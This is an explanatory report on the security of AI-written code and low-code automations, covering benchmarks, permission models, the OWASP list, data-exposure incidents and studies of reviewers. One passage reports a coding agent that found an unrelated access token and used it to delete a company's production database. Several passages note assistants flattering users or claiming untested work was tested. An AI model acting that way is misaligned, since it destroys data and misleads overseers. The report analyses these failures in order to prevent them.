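The widely repeated figure of 45% comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-security tools. In July 2025, it announced that more than 100 language models had introduced vulnerabilities in 45% of cases (Veracode, 2025). A year later, it put the average failure rate at 44%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) presents this as a sign that progress has stalled and recommends Veracode products. This commercial interest is a reason to look at what the company measured, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

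Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 short coding tasks covering four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a single function from a comment describing what the function should do, and the function can be written securely or insecurely. Veracode checks the results with its own scanner. The models work without the tools, tests or human review that a real project might have.

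Pass rates varied widely among the four types of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) lists average pass rates of 87% for choosing sound encryption and 83% for avoiding SQL injection, in which a stranger's text changes a database query. The rate was 15% for cross-site scripting, which plants code in a page that other people then open, and 12% for log injection, which lets someone forge entries in a system's records. The overall figure, that AI code is insecure 45% of the time, is a poor summary of these results because it depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A test of only encryption and SQL injection would have made AI code look fairly safe.

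Veracode's claim that progress has stalled is also open to question. Its best score in 2026 is 68%, for GPT-5.5, which is lower than the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. But Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found improvement when they ran attacks on 380,800 programs written by 32 models. In all seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and withstood the attacks than the oldest did. No family had solved the problem, and among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like Veracode, the study found little improvement in log injection.

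### The newest models on harder tests

Agents score lower on recent benchmarks that give them larger tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project, and had six agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of the project. The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of tasks.

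Haynes (2026), writing for Endor Labs, another security company, reports on newer models in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led the company's public ranking, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1's code worked in 87.2% of tasks and was secure in 37.4%, so more than half of its working solutions were still insecure. Security scores are rising, though. In March, Endor Labs had recorded 17.3% for GPT-5.4.

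The software surrounding a model also affects its score. Endor Labs measured 19% for Claude Fable 5 in one programming tool and 29% in another. A model's score in a professional's tool is therefore only a limited guide to how it will perform inside a low-code platform.

The company's ranking extends an academic benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 79.3% of the agents' working solutions were insecure. All of these tests concentrate on tasks with a known security pitfall, so they overstate how often ordinary requests produce insecure code. They are better evidence that the strongest models still write insecure code more often than not when a task has such a pitfall.

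### From web applications to workflows

A web application built from scratch needs its own login page, password storage and database connection. A low-code platform supplies all of these, which removes many opportunities for error. In Deng and colleagues' audit, faulty login checks and encryption made up about a quarter of the vulnerabilities, and most of those would not arise in a low-code workflow. Nearly half of what Morkonda and colleagues found was careless password handling or a web framework left in testing mode, which would not arise there either.

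Someone still has to choose which identity the automation runs as, which records it may read and who may receive the results, because the platform does not make these decisions. These choices are closely related to broken access control, the largest category in the audit. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. Agents did much worse when security depended on a policy that the instructions left out, succeeding in 18.3% of attempts on access control and in one of 144 attempts on tasks where the code had to withhold certain information.

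Suppose the inactive-user workflow also emails the manager a summary of each reassigned incident. If it runs as the system user, the summary could include details of a confidential complaint that the manager has no right to read. The workflow would still pass every test of whether it reassigns incidents correctly, and the platform's login would not prevent this disclosure, because everyone involved has logged in properly.

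The risk of injection in Python and web code applies in part to low-code automations. A workflow made only of standard steps contains little code to attack, but a business rule may build a database query from user input. The evidence on Python and web code is therefore more relevant to scripts and business rules than to workflows.

Fewer people can also attack an automation inside a company. Anyone on the internet can probe a public web application, but to reach an internal automation, an attacker usually needs an account, or at least a way to submit a ticket or an email. However, the automation may handle more sensitive data and have wider permissions than a hobby project on GitHub.

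For these reasons, the 91% should not serve as an estimate for automations. Size alone makes a large difference. At the density Deng and colleagues found in the smallest applications, a 100-line business rule would have at most about a one in twelve chance of containing a vulnerability. But an organisation with a thousand such rules could expect about 85 vulnerabilities, and wouldn't know where they were. These figures are only illustrative, because they rest on 15 applications and density may be higher still in very short programs.

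### Would a person have done better?

No published study appears to compare AI-written and human-written automations on the same task. Kahn and Hastings included no human-written scripts, and Deng and colleagues included no human-written applications. Deng and colleagues print industry figures next to their own but warn against comparing the two directly, because the samples and methods differ too much. Broken access control appeared in 64% of the AI-written applications and in 3.74% of applications in the industry data.

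Studies of ordinary programming have had mixed results. According to a summary by Morkonda and colleagues, Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than those without one, Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference, and Asare and colleagues found that AI and human developers performed about equally. All three studies tested early assistants, and their participants or human-written examples came from programming rather than office work.

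Without AI, a citizen developer would usually build the workflow by hand in the platform's diagram editor. Few citizen developers have security training, so the handmade version might leave out the same permission checks.

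## Whose permissions does an automation use, and what can it expose?

An automation can read and change whatever its run-as identity can. If that identity has wide access, everyone who uses the automation may gain some of it, even when the code has no mistakes. The identity is usually configured outside the code, so a reviewer who reads only the code will miss it.

An automation usually runs with the permissions of its builder, its current user, or a service account, which is meant for software and belongs to no particular person.

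### Builder, user or service account

When an automation runs with its builder's permissions, colleagues can use it to do things they couldn't do themselves. Often that is the purpose. For example, a receptionist can book a van in a fleet system without having an account there. But colleagues can also reach data that nobody meant them to see.

When an automation runs as the current user, it has only that person's access. This is usually safer for the data, but the result then depends on who starts the automation. The inactive-user workflow, for example, fails for a clerk who can't edit incidents. Running as the current user also lets the builder misuse other people's access. In an example from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, a developer shares an app with an administrator. The app does its stated job, but it also uses the administrator's permissions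 to raise the developer's own.

A service account can be limited to the access that one job needs, and it isn't tied to an employee who might leave the company. OWASP recommends using one for any shared app and monitoring what the account does. But everyone who can use the automation can still use the account's access. In another OWASP example, an administrator connects an app to the company's source code through a service account that can open every project, and any employee can then use the connection to reach code they normally can't open.

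| Run-as identity | What it lets other people do | Name in the other system's log | When the builder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Users act with the builder's access | Builder | The automation may stop, or keep using the old access |
| Current user | The builder's code acts with each user's access | User | Usually no change |
| Service account | Users act with the account's access | Service account | Usually no change, but someone must take over responsibility |

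A single workflow can use several identities. In Power Automate, the owner of a shared workflow chooses whether each connector uses the owner's connection or the user's. The default is the user's, according to Microsoft's *Share by using the run-only option*. In one of Microsoft's examples, a workflow files a bug report through the user's connection and then sends a confirmation email through the owner's. If it used the owner's connection for both, the owner would appear as the author of every bug report.

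### An app that uses its builder's login

Suppose a payroll analyst has AI build an app where employees can look up how much leave they have left. The AI produces the screen and the query, and the analyst supplies the username and password they use to open the database of leave balances. The same login can also read salaries.

When a colleague opens the app, the platform queries the database under the analyst's login. The database checks whether the analyst may read the records and returns them. It doesn't check the colleague's permissions, because it receives no information about the colleague. The app then filters the results so that the colleague sees only one balance. The database logs the query under the analyst's name, so if someone uses the app to copy the records of 3,000 employees, the log will attribute the copying to the analyst.

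Microsoft calls this an implicitly shared connection and warns that a filter inside the app does not protect the data. In the older form of the feature, sharing the app also gave every user the connection. A colleague could use that connection to build a second app without the filter and read everything the analyst's login could read, including the salaries. If the login could edit records, the colleague could edit them too. Microsoft discouraged such connections except where the data was already public.

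New apps use a safer form, which Microsoft released in January 2024. Microsoft's *General availability of Secure Implicit Connections* explains that users no longer receive the connection. The app sends its requests to an intermediary, which accepts only that app's requests and only the kinds of query the app contains. The second app would therefore fail. But requests still reach the database under the analyst's login alone, and Microsoft still tells builders to put any filter that matters for security on the server. Organisations also have to convert their older apps and revoke the connections that users already hold.

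A more thorough solution is for employees to connect as themselves to a database with row-level security, which is a set of rules about which rows of a table each user may read. The database then returns only the colleague's own balance, whatever the app requests, and the log records the access under the colleague's name. Somebody has to write the rules, though, and a person who has just asked for a leave app may not know that such rules exist.

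### The OWASP list

The leave app is almost a textbook case of "account impersonation", the second entry in OWASP's Top 10 for Citizen Development. The list covers software that business users and hobbyists build with low-code platforms, AI coding assistants or AI agents. OWASP wrote it mainly for the security staff who have to secure that software.

| Rank | Entry | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blind trust | Builders accept generated code or templates without checking them |
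| 2 | Account impersonation | An app acts under its creator's identity or a shared one |
| 3 | Authorization misuse | A connection has more access than its job needs, or keeps it too long |
| 4 | Sensitive data leakage and handling failures | Data ends up somewhere with weaker protection |
| 5 | Authentication and secure communication failures | Logins are weak, or data travels unencrypted |
| 6 | Vulnerable and untrusted components | Flawed or malicious templates and packages spread from app to app |
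| 7 | Security misconfiguration | Unsafe default settings stay in place |
| 8 | Injection handling failures | Text from outside runs as a command |
| 9 | Asset management failures | Nobody owns, updates or remembers the app |
| 10 | Security logging and monitoring failures | Logs are missing, or contain secrets |

The order of the list is based on expert judgement. OWASP names the people who wrote and reviewed it but describes no survey or count of incidents behind it. An earlier OWASP list, supported by the security company Zenity, covered only low-code platforms. It put account impersonation first and included a request for data on how common each problem was. The new list puts blind trust first because OWASP thinks it makes all the other risks worse. An organisation can use the list to check that a review has covered the main dangers, but not to work out which of them it is most likely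 to face.

Account impersonation concerns whose account an app uses when it acts. In one of OWASP's examples, employees enter personal information in a form and can't tell that the app stores it in the developer's personal email account. OWASP also warns that coding agents may create or reuse service accounts that nobody supervises.

Authorization misuse concerns how much a connection is allowed to do and for how long. OWASP describes a sales analyst who builds an app to copy sales figures into a spreadsheet. The app needs to read only one kind of report, but the analyst lets it "read and write all data" because that is quicker to set up.

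An automation can leak data even when every permission is correct. A product manager asks an AI assistant for a script that summarises support tickets in the company's chat system. The manager may read the tickets and post in the chat, so both systems allow the script to run. The script posts customers' account numbers to a channel with more than 200 employees, most of whom have no access to the tickets. Neither system checks whether ticket data may be posted in the chat. One of OWASP's remedies is to limit connectors to an approved list, which policy-as-code can enforce.

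### Credentials that outlast their purpose

An automation that runs unattended needs a stored credential, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that a program sends in place of a password) or a token that another system issued after somebody logged in. Anyone who obtains the credential can use it without the automation. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an employee gives a personal API key to an AI assistant, which writes the key into the script and requests admin access to avoid permission errors. Colleagues then copy the script with the key in it. OWASP also describes a platform that encrypts a database password while the app runs but leaves it readable when somebody exports the app.

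An app with too much access tends to keep it, because the app still works. In the sales example, a colleague clones the analyst's app for another purpose, and the clone uses the same connection. Months later the analyst moves to a different job, but several workflows still run on the analyst's account, which can change any customer record.

If the builder leaves the company, the automation may stop. Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die with the person* points out that adding a co-owner to a workflow doesn't move its connections, so colleagues can have full editing rights over a workflow that no longer runs. Microsoft tells organisations to replace the credentials when they remove an owner. People are more likely to notice a stopped workflow than a token that still works for a former employee's forgotten app, so somebody has to look for unused connections and retire them.

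### Power Apps portals, 2021

People made serious permission mistakes on low-code platforms before AI wrote any of the software. In 2021, the security company UpGuard found that many public websites built with Power Apps let anyone retrieve private records. Its report *By Design* (2021) traces this to one default setting. A site's builder could publish a list of records as a feed for other programs to read. Unless the builder also switched on "Enable Table Permissions" for that list, the feed ignored the table's access rules, and anonymous visitors could read the records.

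UpGuard notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself, that a total of 38 million records were exposed, including vaccination appointments and Social Security numbers. UpGuard counted over a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals, so OWASP's retelling is wrong to mention thousands of exposed portals. The exposed data was not necessarily stolen. In Indiana's case, the logs showed that only UpGuard had accessed it.

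Microsoft at first closed UpGuard's report, saying the behaviour was "by design". According to Jercich's *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*, Microsoft told a reporter that only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way. It later released a tool that finds open lists, and it turned on table permissions by default for new portals.

Microsoft had warned about the setting in its documentation all along, and several of the government bodies had done security reviews without noticing the problem. The incident is good evidence that a warning cannot make up for an unsafe default, but it provides no evidence about whether AI is more careful than people. An AI builder could leave the same setting off, and the new default would protect that builder's users too.

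### The Lovable database flaw, 2025

AI did write the applications in the second incident, CVE-2025-48757. Sites generated by Lovable ran mostly in the visitor's browser, which sent queries directly to a database run by another company, Supabase. Often, only row-level security rules kept a visitor from reading other people's data. Where those rules were missing or wrong, the visitor could edit the query and receive the whole table.

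*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. Of these, 170 (10.3%) had inadequate database rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services. On one site, Palmer could also write to the database and added a record marked "paid" without paying. The scan covered only homepages and was done without logging in, so it probably missed some exposed data. Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor, but an engineer at another company found the same flaw independently.

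*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Lovable's remedy was a scanner that examined a site before publication. According to Palmer, the scanner checked whether the site had any row-level rules but not whether they were right.

Lovable disputes that the flaw was its own, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their application (NIST, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, 2025). Customers who need an AI to write their database rules can hardly be expected to audit them, though the argument would be fair if Lovable sold database tools to programmers. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Lovable had also told customers their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". It quotes Alex Stamos, a security chief, who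 thinks it is possible to connect users directly to a database safely, but that the odds of doing so are "extremely low".

The case shows that AI can build a working application but leave its data open, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that broken access control was the most common kind of flaw. It is weaker evidence about automations inside a company platform, because Lovable's customers started with new databases that had no access rules, whereas a ServiceNow workflow usually works with tables that administrators have already restricted.

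Employees sometimes build apps outside the company platform. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Some of the tools had made apps public by default, much as Power Apps had done with its lists five years earlier.

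Replit's chief executive objected, telling Axios that anyone is supposed to be able to open a public app. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses needed to investigate the rest. The 5,000 figure is therefore one security company's count, though Axios's own checks leave little doubt that the problem is real.

### The deleted database, 2026

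The third incident involved the loss of data rather than its exposure. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete the storage that held the database.

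PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that Railway had not warned that the same token could delete production data, as quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is that Railway offered narrower tokens but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the difference obvious.

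The backups also seemed to be gone, and the most recent copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at a separate site for disaster recovery.

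Anyone who deleted the same storage through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both kinds of deletion.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, attribute the loss to an over-privileged credential and the lack of any step where a person had to confirm. This seems right. A token that could only change domains would have made the agent's bad decision harmless, and PocketOS could have relied on that limit without knowing how the agent reasons.

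The agent was a programmer's tool, and the incident involved no citizen developer or stored automation. If a step failed in a finished workflow like the inactive-user example, the workflow would simply fail, without looking for another credential. The incident is more relevant to agents that build automations or carry out tasks themselves, since they may use any credential they can access, including ones nobody meant to give them.

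### What inherited permissions limit

A common argument for building on a company platform is that AI-written automations get no permissions beyond those the organisation has already set. This is largely true. If neither the builder nor the user may read a table of confidential complaints, a workflow that runs with either person's permissions can't read it either, however the request was worded and whatever the model wrote.

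The protection has gaps even on the platforms that offer it. A ServiceNow workflow that runs as the system user may have far more access than the person who asked for the workflow. A workflow that runs with an employee's own permissions also gets any that should have been removed. An employee who still has access to the finance tables from a previous role may never open them, but a workflow that searches every table the employee can read will search them too.

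Inheriting permissions can even cause the harm. The leave app inherited the analyst's exact permissions and made them available to everyone else, and the agent at PocketOS did only what its token permitted.

Permissions also don't limit how many records an automation can change. An employee with the right to edit incidents is unlikely to reassign 10,000 of them by mistake, because it would take days, but a loop with a faulty filter can do it before anyone notices. If the inactive-user workflow has a role that covers only incidents, the same fault can't affect payroll or customer data, but it can still assign every incident in the company to the wrong person.

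## Can the person who asked for an automation check it?

A faulty filter does no damage if somebody catches it before the workflow goes live. In the simplest deployments, only the person who typed the request is in a position to catch it. That person often knows the job better than any reviewer would, but usually can't read the code.

On current evidence, organisations can't rely on the person who requested an automation to find its errors. In the most relevant study, business professionals missed serious flaws even though the researchers had told them to expect mistakes and offered them money for finding them. A diagram of the steps seems to help a lot, but mainly with errors that show up in the diagram's structure. Neither finding comes from a study of people checking automations on a company platform.

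### Eight analyses for marketing professionals

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether people in marketing, sales and business development could find flaws in an AI's data analyses. All 10 participants in their first survey had a degree and used marketing data at work at least monthly, and none had professional experience in programming or data science.

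The model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code for eight tasks using 27 weeks of records from an imaginary TV company. It then explained its methods and results in plain language, and participants saw only this explanation. The researchers corrected the explanation by hand wherever it didn't match the code, so it was more reliable than what an ordinary user gets.

| Task | One flaw in the AI's answer | Could lead directly to a bad decision |
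|---|---|---|
| Add new variables that help predict sales | Leaves out the delayed effects of marketing | No |
| Choose the best model for predicting sales | Reports accuracy in a form that is hard to interpret | Yes |
| Adjust the drivers of sales to maximise them | Adjusts a competitor's online advertising, which the company doesn't control | Yes |
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Yes |
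| Explain why similar weeks had different sales | Mentions outside factors without discussing any, such as holidays | No |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Measures only same-week effects | Yes |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | No |
| Estimate the effect of promotions and discounts | Assumes each extra promotion works as well as the last | Yes |

Participants had good reasons to check carefully. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

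Even so, they found no flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one participant, and all 10 participants missed some of the flaws that could lead directly to a bad decision. For example, nobody objected when the AI limited every driver of sales to its past range, although spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious thing to try.

A lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain why participants missed flaws, because 72.2% of the flaws they did find involved technical content. Most participants also didn't notice that the analysis of sales peaks left out holidays, although ordinary marketing knowledge is enough to spot this. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting.

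A second survey, with 18 people, tested two ways of making the explanations easier to judge. One divided the text into clearly marked steps. The other also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different measure of accuracy. Nine people judged each version of each task.

Clear steps substantially helped people notice only one flaw, the single tested price. Eight of nine people noticed it, compared with five of 10 in the first survey. When the explanation also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, but those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives, which may just have prompted people to think harder. With groups this small, even the gap between eight of nine and five of 10 could be due to chance.

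The study also used an old model. A current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but that wouldn't make people better at finding the ones that remain. The difference in task creates more uncertainty. A workflow with four parts is easier to follow than a sales forecast, and people may be more alert when the data is their own, so requesters might do better at checking a simple automation.

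### Why people overlook what is missing

Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. In the first task, nobody named a variable that the AI should have added. Readers can compare a wrong statement with what they know, but to notice an omission they need their own idea of what the page should contain.

Suppose the AI explains that when a user becomes inactive, the workflow reassigns that person's incidents to the person's manager. If the AI wrote "assistant" instead of "manager", the requester would probably object at once.

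A missing permission check is harder to spot. Suppose one of the incidents is a confidential complaint about the manager, and the platform lets people read any incident assigned to them. A workflow running as the system user would reassign the complaint to the manager, and the explanation would still be accurate. To find the flaw, the requester has to ask who will be able to read each incident after it is reassigned. A requester who had thought of that would probably have mentioned it in the request.

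Omissions of this kind are typical of AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, describes the code that AI assistants write as plausible but incomplete in its security unless the engineer explicitly asks for more. As professionals, these engineers at least know what to ask for.

### Confidence in insecure code

A requester who finds no errors in an automation may conclude that it has none. The best-known evidence on such confidence, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave five short programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students, 33 of whom could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex.

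The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to add a name and an age to a database, 36% of them wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their own code as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. People whose code was insecure also tended to trust the AI more. The assistant's overall effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

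Later work casts doubt on the claim that AI makes programmers' code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. Their average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively. The AI groups scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Programming experience did improve security, and several experienced participants described using that experience, which an office worker lacks, to check and correct Gemini's code.

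The finding about misplaced confidence has held up better, although AI may not be the cause. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but none of the working solutions was fully secure. Developers acknowledged that a solution was insecure in only 11 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it. That difference was not significant either, so professionals apparently overestimate the security of their code with or without AI.

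Scientists are closer to citizen developers, since they write code to get other work done and many have no formal training in it. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), O'Brien interviewed 14 of them and examined logs of their conversations with AI. Their most common check was to run the code and look at the output. They were generally confident they would catch errors, but the logs contained several cases where the AI had introduced behaviour the scientists didn't intend.

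There are few studies of people who can't program at all. *Vibe coding* (2025) analyzes videos of people vibe coding and concludes that doing it well requires expertise, but none of the videos showed a non-programmer.

### Asking the AI whether it is right

Some of the scientists checked code by relying on the AI's own explanation of it. This is circular, because the explanation may contain the same misreading as the code.

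The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also notes that models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. It warns people not to treat an AI's agreement as proof that code is correct or secure, and recommends asking neutral questions that don't suggest a preferred answer.

The question "This only moves open incidents, doesn't it?" invites a yes. A neutral question such as "Which incidents will this workflow change?" is better, because a truthful answer would mention the closed ones. But the requester still has to choose what to ask about, and a neutral question about open and closed incidents is unlikely to produce an answer about confidential complaints.

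A general request for a security review covers more problems. Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of their participants' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard. In the harder task, which involved access to a Gmail account, it didn't mention three standard protections that were missing from every solution. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, and a newer model would probably do better.

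Users may also misunderstand what an assistant can do. O'Brien and Santos Alves (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python and examined 754 by hand for signs of these misconceptions. They recommend that tools show their capabilities outside the conversation. For an automation, the platform could do this by keeping a test record. If the assistant only says that it has tested the workflow, the requester can't tell whether it ran anything.

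### Diagrams

Virk and Liu gave their participants only text and acknowledge that visual explanations might suit non-programmers better. A low-code platform can show the requester a diagram, a trial run or the records that will change. If these aids work well enough, the requester may not need to understand the code.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, reports that most of the evidence on checking practices consists of recommendations rather than measurements of their effect.

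The best test of diagrams comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*. They built a tool that turns the record of an AI agent's finished task into a workflow diagram. Users can open each step to see its input and output, and can rerun it. Twenty regular users of AI agents, seven of whom had recently built or edited a workflow, reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the agent had done what the workplace scenario required. They always saw the prompt, the agent's progress and the output, but saw the diagram in only half of the sessions.

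With the diagram, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

| Error in the finished task | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
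| Agent added all customer reviews instead of only new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most with errors that changed its structure. The swapped articles appeared as two arrows leading to the wrong places. The missing book list appeared as a missing branch, and one participant remarked, "There should be a third branch." Participants could spot this omission because the scenario told them there should be three lists. The requester in the inactive-user example has no such description of who may read a complaint.

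The customer reviews case is the closest match to the closed incidents problem, since both lack a filter. The agent read the existing reviews but never used them to exclude old ones. The diagram showed this as a missing link between two steps, but four of the six people who had the diagram overlooked it.

Accuracy also varied with how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them had seen three CVs go in and three rows come out, and "assumed it worked". Those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. But participants chose their own methods, so part of this difference may come from how careful they were.

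Every task in the study contained an error, so the results don't show how often a diagram leads people to reject good work. The participants were aged 18 to 32 and used AI agents every week, so they had more practice with them than many office workers do. Still, the improvement is large enough to justify showing requesters the diagram by default. Low-code platforms already draw one for a workflow, but a script or business rule would need a tool to produce one.

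A diagram can also show warnings. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) describes a checker that finds incompatible parts in image-generation workflows. It rejected 67% of the failing workflows that users had reported and the researchers had reproduced, and it raised no false alarms on workflows known to work. The researchers also report that its messages help users locate faults and choose valid repairs.

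### Stating the expected result

Requesters can also state what should happen and let a program compare that with the code. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for AI-written web applications. It is meant to catch silent failures, such as a shopping page that displays "Discount applied!" without changing the total. The user clicks on the discount button and then on the total, which creates a rule that the button must update the total. The tool then checks the code for any path on which the update doesn't happen.

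In four test applications, the tool caught all 30 planted faults without a false alarm. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 with a detailed prompt, caught 26. But each fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written, so the result doesn't show whether office workers would think of the right rules. The tool also doesn't check whether a value was calculated correctly, only where it came from.

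Test cases have the same weakness. A requester can give the dummy user a closed incident and check that it isn't moved, but only if they think of closed incidents. If they don't, their test will pass even if the automation moves them.

An AI could help by suggesting the rules. Vir and colleagues had three models write rules for a shopping application, and nearly all the rules made sense, although many contained errors of syntax or naming. For the inactive-user workflow, a model might propose a rule that an incident may go only to someone already allowed to read it. The requester would then only have to accept or reject the rule, which is much easier than noticing that a check is missing. But the model could leave out the rule for the same reason it left out the check.

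### Previews and lists of affected records

A preview runs the automation's search on real records and shows what it would change, without changing anything. No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether previews help people check AI-written automations, so the evidence for them is indirect. Some of Virk and Liu's participants asked for concrete data instead of abstract measures, and one, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results."

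The inactive-user workflow is well suited to a preview. If the requester picks a colleague who left last month and sees that the workflow would reassign 9 open incidents and 403 closed ones, they can spot the problem without knowing any code. The totals matter more than the full list, because a requester is unlikely to read 412 rows. Two participants in the study by Wu and colleagues admitted they hadn't read through long outputs.

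A preview that lists only incident numbers and new assignees would not reveal the missing permission check. If it also showed that three incidents would become readable to someone who can't read them now, the requester would have to consider whether that person should have access, and may well know. To show this, the platform would have to compare each record's access rules before and after the change, and display the result even if nobody asked for it.

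A preview also covers only the records that exist when somebody runs it. If every current employee has a manager on file, the preview won't show what happens to the incidents of an employee without one.

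## Who else reviews it, and what do official rules and guidance require?

A preview helps only if its reader knows what to ask. A platform administrator might ask who can read a reassigned incident, and an auditor might ask whether the automation affects the accounts. On many low-code platforms, an automation can go live without either of them hearing about it.

No general law requires a second person to review an AI-written automation. Some organisations have binding duties that amount to review, mainly EU financial firms, companies listed in the United States and organisations that handle personal data under EU law. Official guidance advises everyone else to review more strictly as the risk rises. AI reviewers are now worth using, but the best one in a large test on open-source projects missed more than a quarter of the known bugs.

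### Why ordinary review misses these automations

Professional programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, a page where colleagues can see which lines would change and object before anyone accepts the change. An automation made in a chat panel often has no such page. On ServiceNow, one administrator can write the prompt, approve the plan and deploy the result. Bargury (2024) argues in *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good* that low-code work doesn't really follow the usual software development process. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security tools for low-code platforms.

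Some builders also work directly in production. Someone who generates a ServiceNow workflow there only has to activate it. This is a plausible risk, but there appears to be no published count of how often it happens.

An automation has to be listed before anyone can review it. Zeltser argues in *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* that organisations can't expect employees to register their own apps. He cites a 2026 report by Retool in which 60% of respondents had built software outside IT oversight in the past year. Retool sells a platform for building internal software, and its respondents may not resemble office workers in general.

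A reviewer who doesn't know the platform can look in the wrong place. The best evidence is the 2021 Power Apps data exposure, which several government bodies missed in their security reviews. The fault was a setting that someone used to reading code would have had little reason to check.

Reviewers may also face more changes than they can read. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human review can't keep up with AI-written code, but doesn't measure the gap. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, also offers the opinion that companies now create software faster than they can adapt their risk management. The evidence is firmer for a related task, checking reported security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the project behind curl, a widely used program, ended its rewards for such reports after AI-generated submissions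 drove the share of confirmed ones below 5%. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a larger reward scheme, the Internet Bug Bounty, because the volume of reports had overwhelmed the people sorting them.

### Interviews with twelve practitioners

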